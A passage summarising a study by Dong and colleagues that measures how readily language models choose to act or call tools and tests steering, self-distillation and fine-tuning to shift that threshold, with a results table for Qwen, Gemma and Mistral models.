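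Dong and colleagues also tried to change each quantity. In the first method, steering, they found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its own "Yes" and "No" answers, then pushed the activity along it. On When2Call, the more reluctant of the two Mistral-Small releases called a tool 37% of the time before steering and 55% after, and its criterion moved from 0.39 to -0.13. Accuracy fell by three points because false alarms rose along with hits. Steering had weaker effects in other models. Of 16 models tested, 11 moved significantly towards acting, and only four of those passed every control.

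The second method trained a model to copy the answers of its own steered version, so that the change became permanent. The third trained it on the correct answers. The table gives results on questions the researchers kept out of training.

| Model | Before: a, τ, accuracy | After copying the steered version | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33, 60% | 0.55, -2.11, 64% | 1.09, -0.02, 78% |
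| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88, 65% | 0.73, +0.86, 70% | 1.22, +0.18, 83% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.36, +2.17, 59% | 0.35, +0.30, 61% | 1.56, -0.41, 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, above +3, 59% | 0.42, +0.19, 62% | 1.16, +0.08, 79% |

Copying the steered version shifted the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity, although the data do not rule out a moderate change for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Training on correct answers improved both the criterion and sensitivity, and it raised accuracy far more than copying did. The gain in sensitivity did not reliably carry over to other tests.

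The shift in criterion carried over to six other tests, where the models moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and test that the researchers could score. The reversed questions confirmed that part of this shift was a stronger preference for "Yes". But on two tests without a "Yes" answer, the two models the researchers checked still moved further towards acting than copies trained only to say "Yes" more often.

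Steering a model towards acting raised balanced accuracy by up to six points where the model had been too reluctant. Where it had been too ready to act, accuracy usually fell or stayed about the same, with one drop of about ten points. An accuracy score alone would not have predicted which would happen. Nor could the researchers rely on τ from FLIPACT, because it did not consistently predict a model's criterion on other tests (the correlation was -0.01 for When2Call). They had to measure the criterion separately on each test, and fifty labelled examples were usually enough. Steering towards acting had lowered accuracy in 12 of the 25 pairings of five models with five tests. When the researchers used the labelled examples to choose the direction and strength of the steering, accuracy fell in only one. On tests with a fixed answer token, adding a constant to that token's score worked just as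 well.
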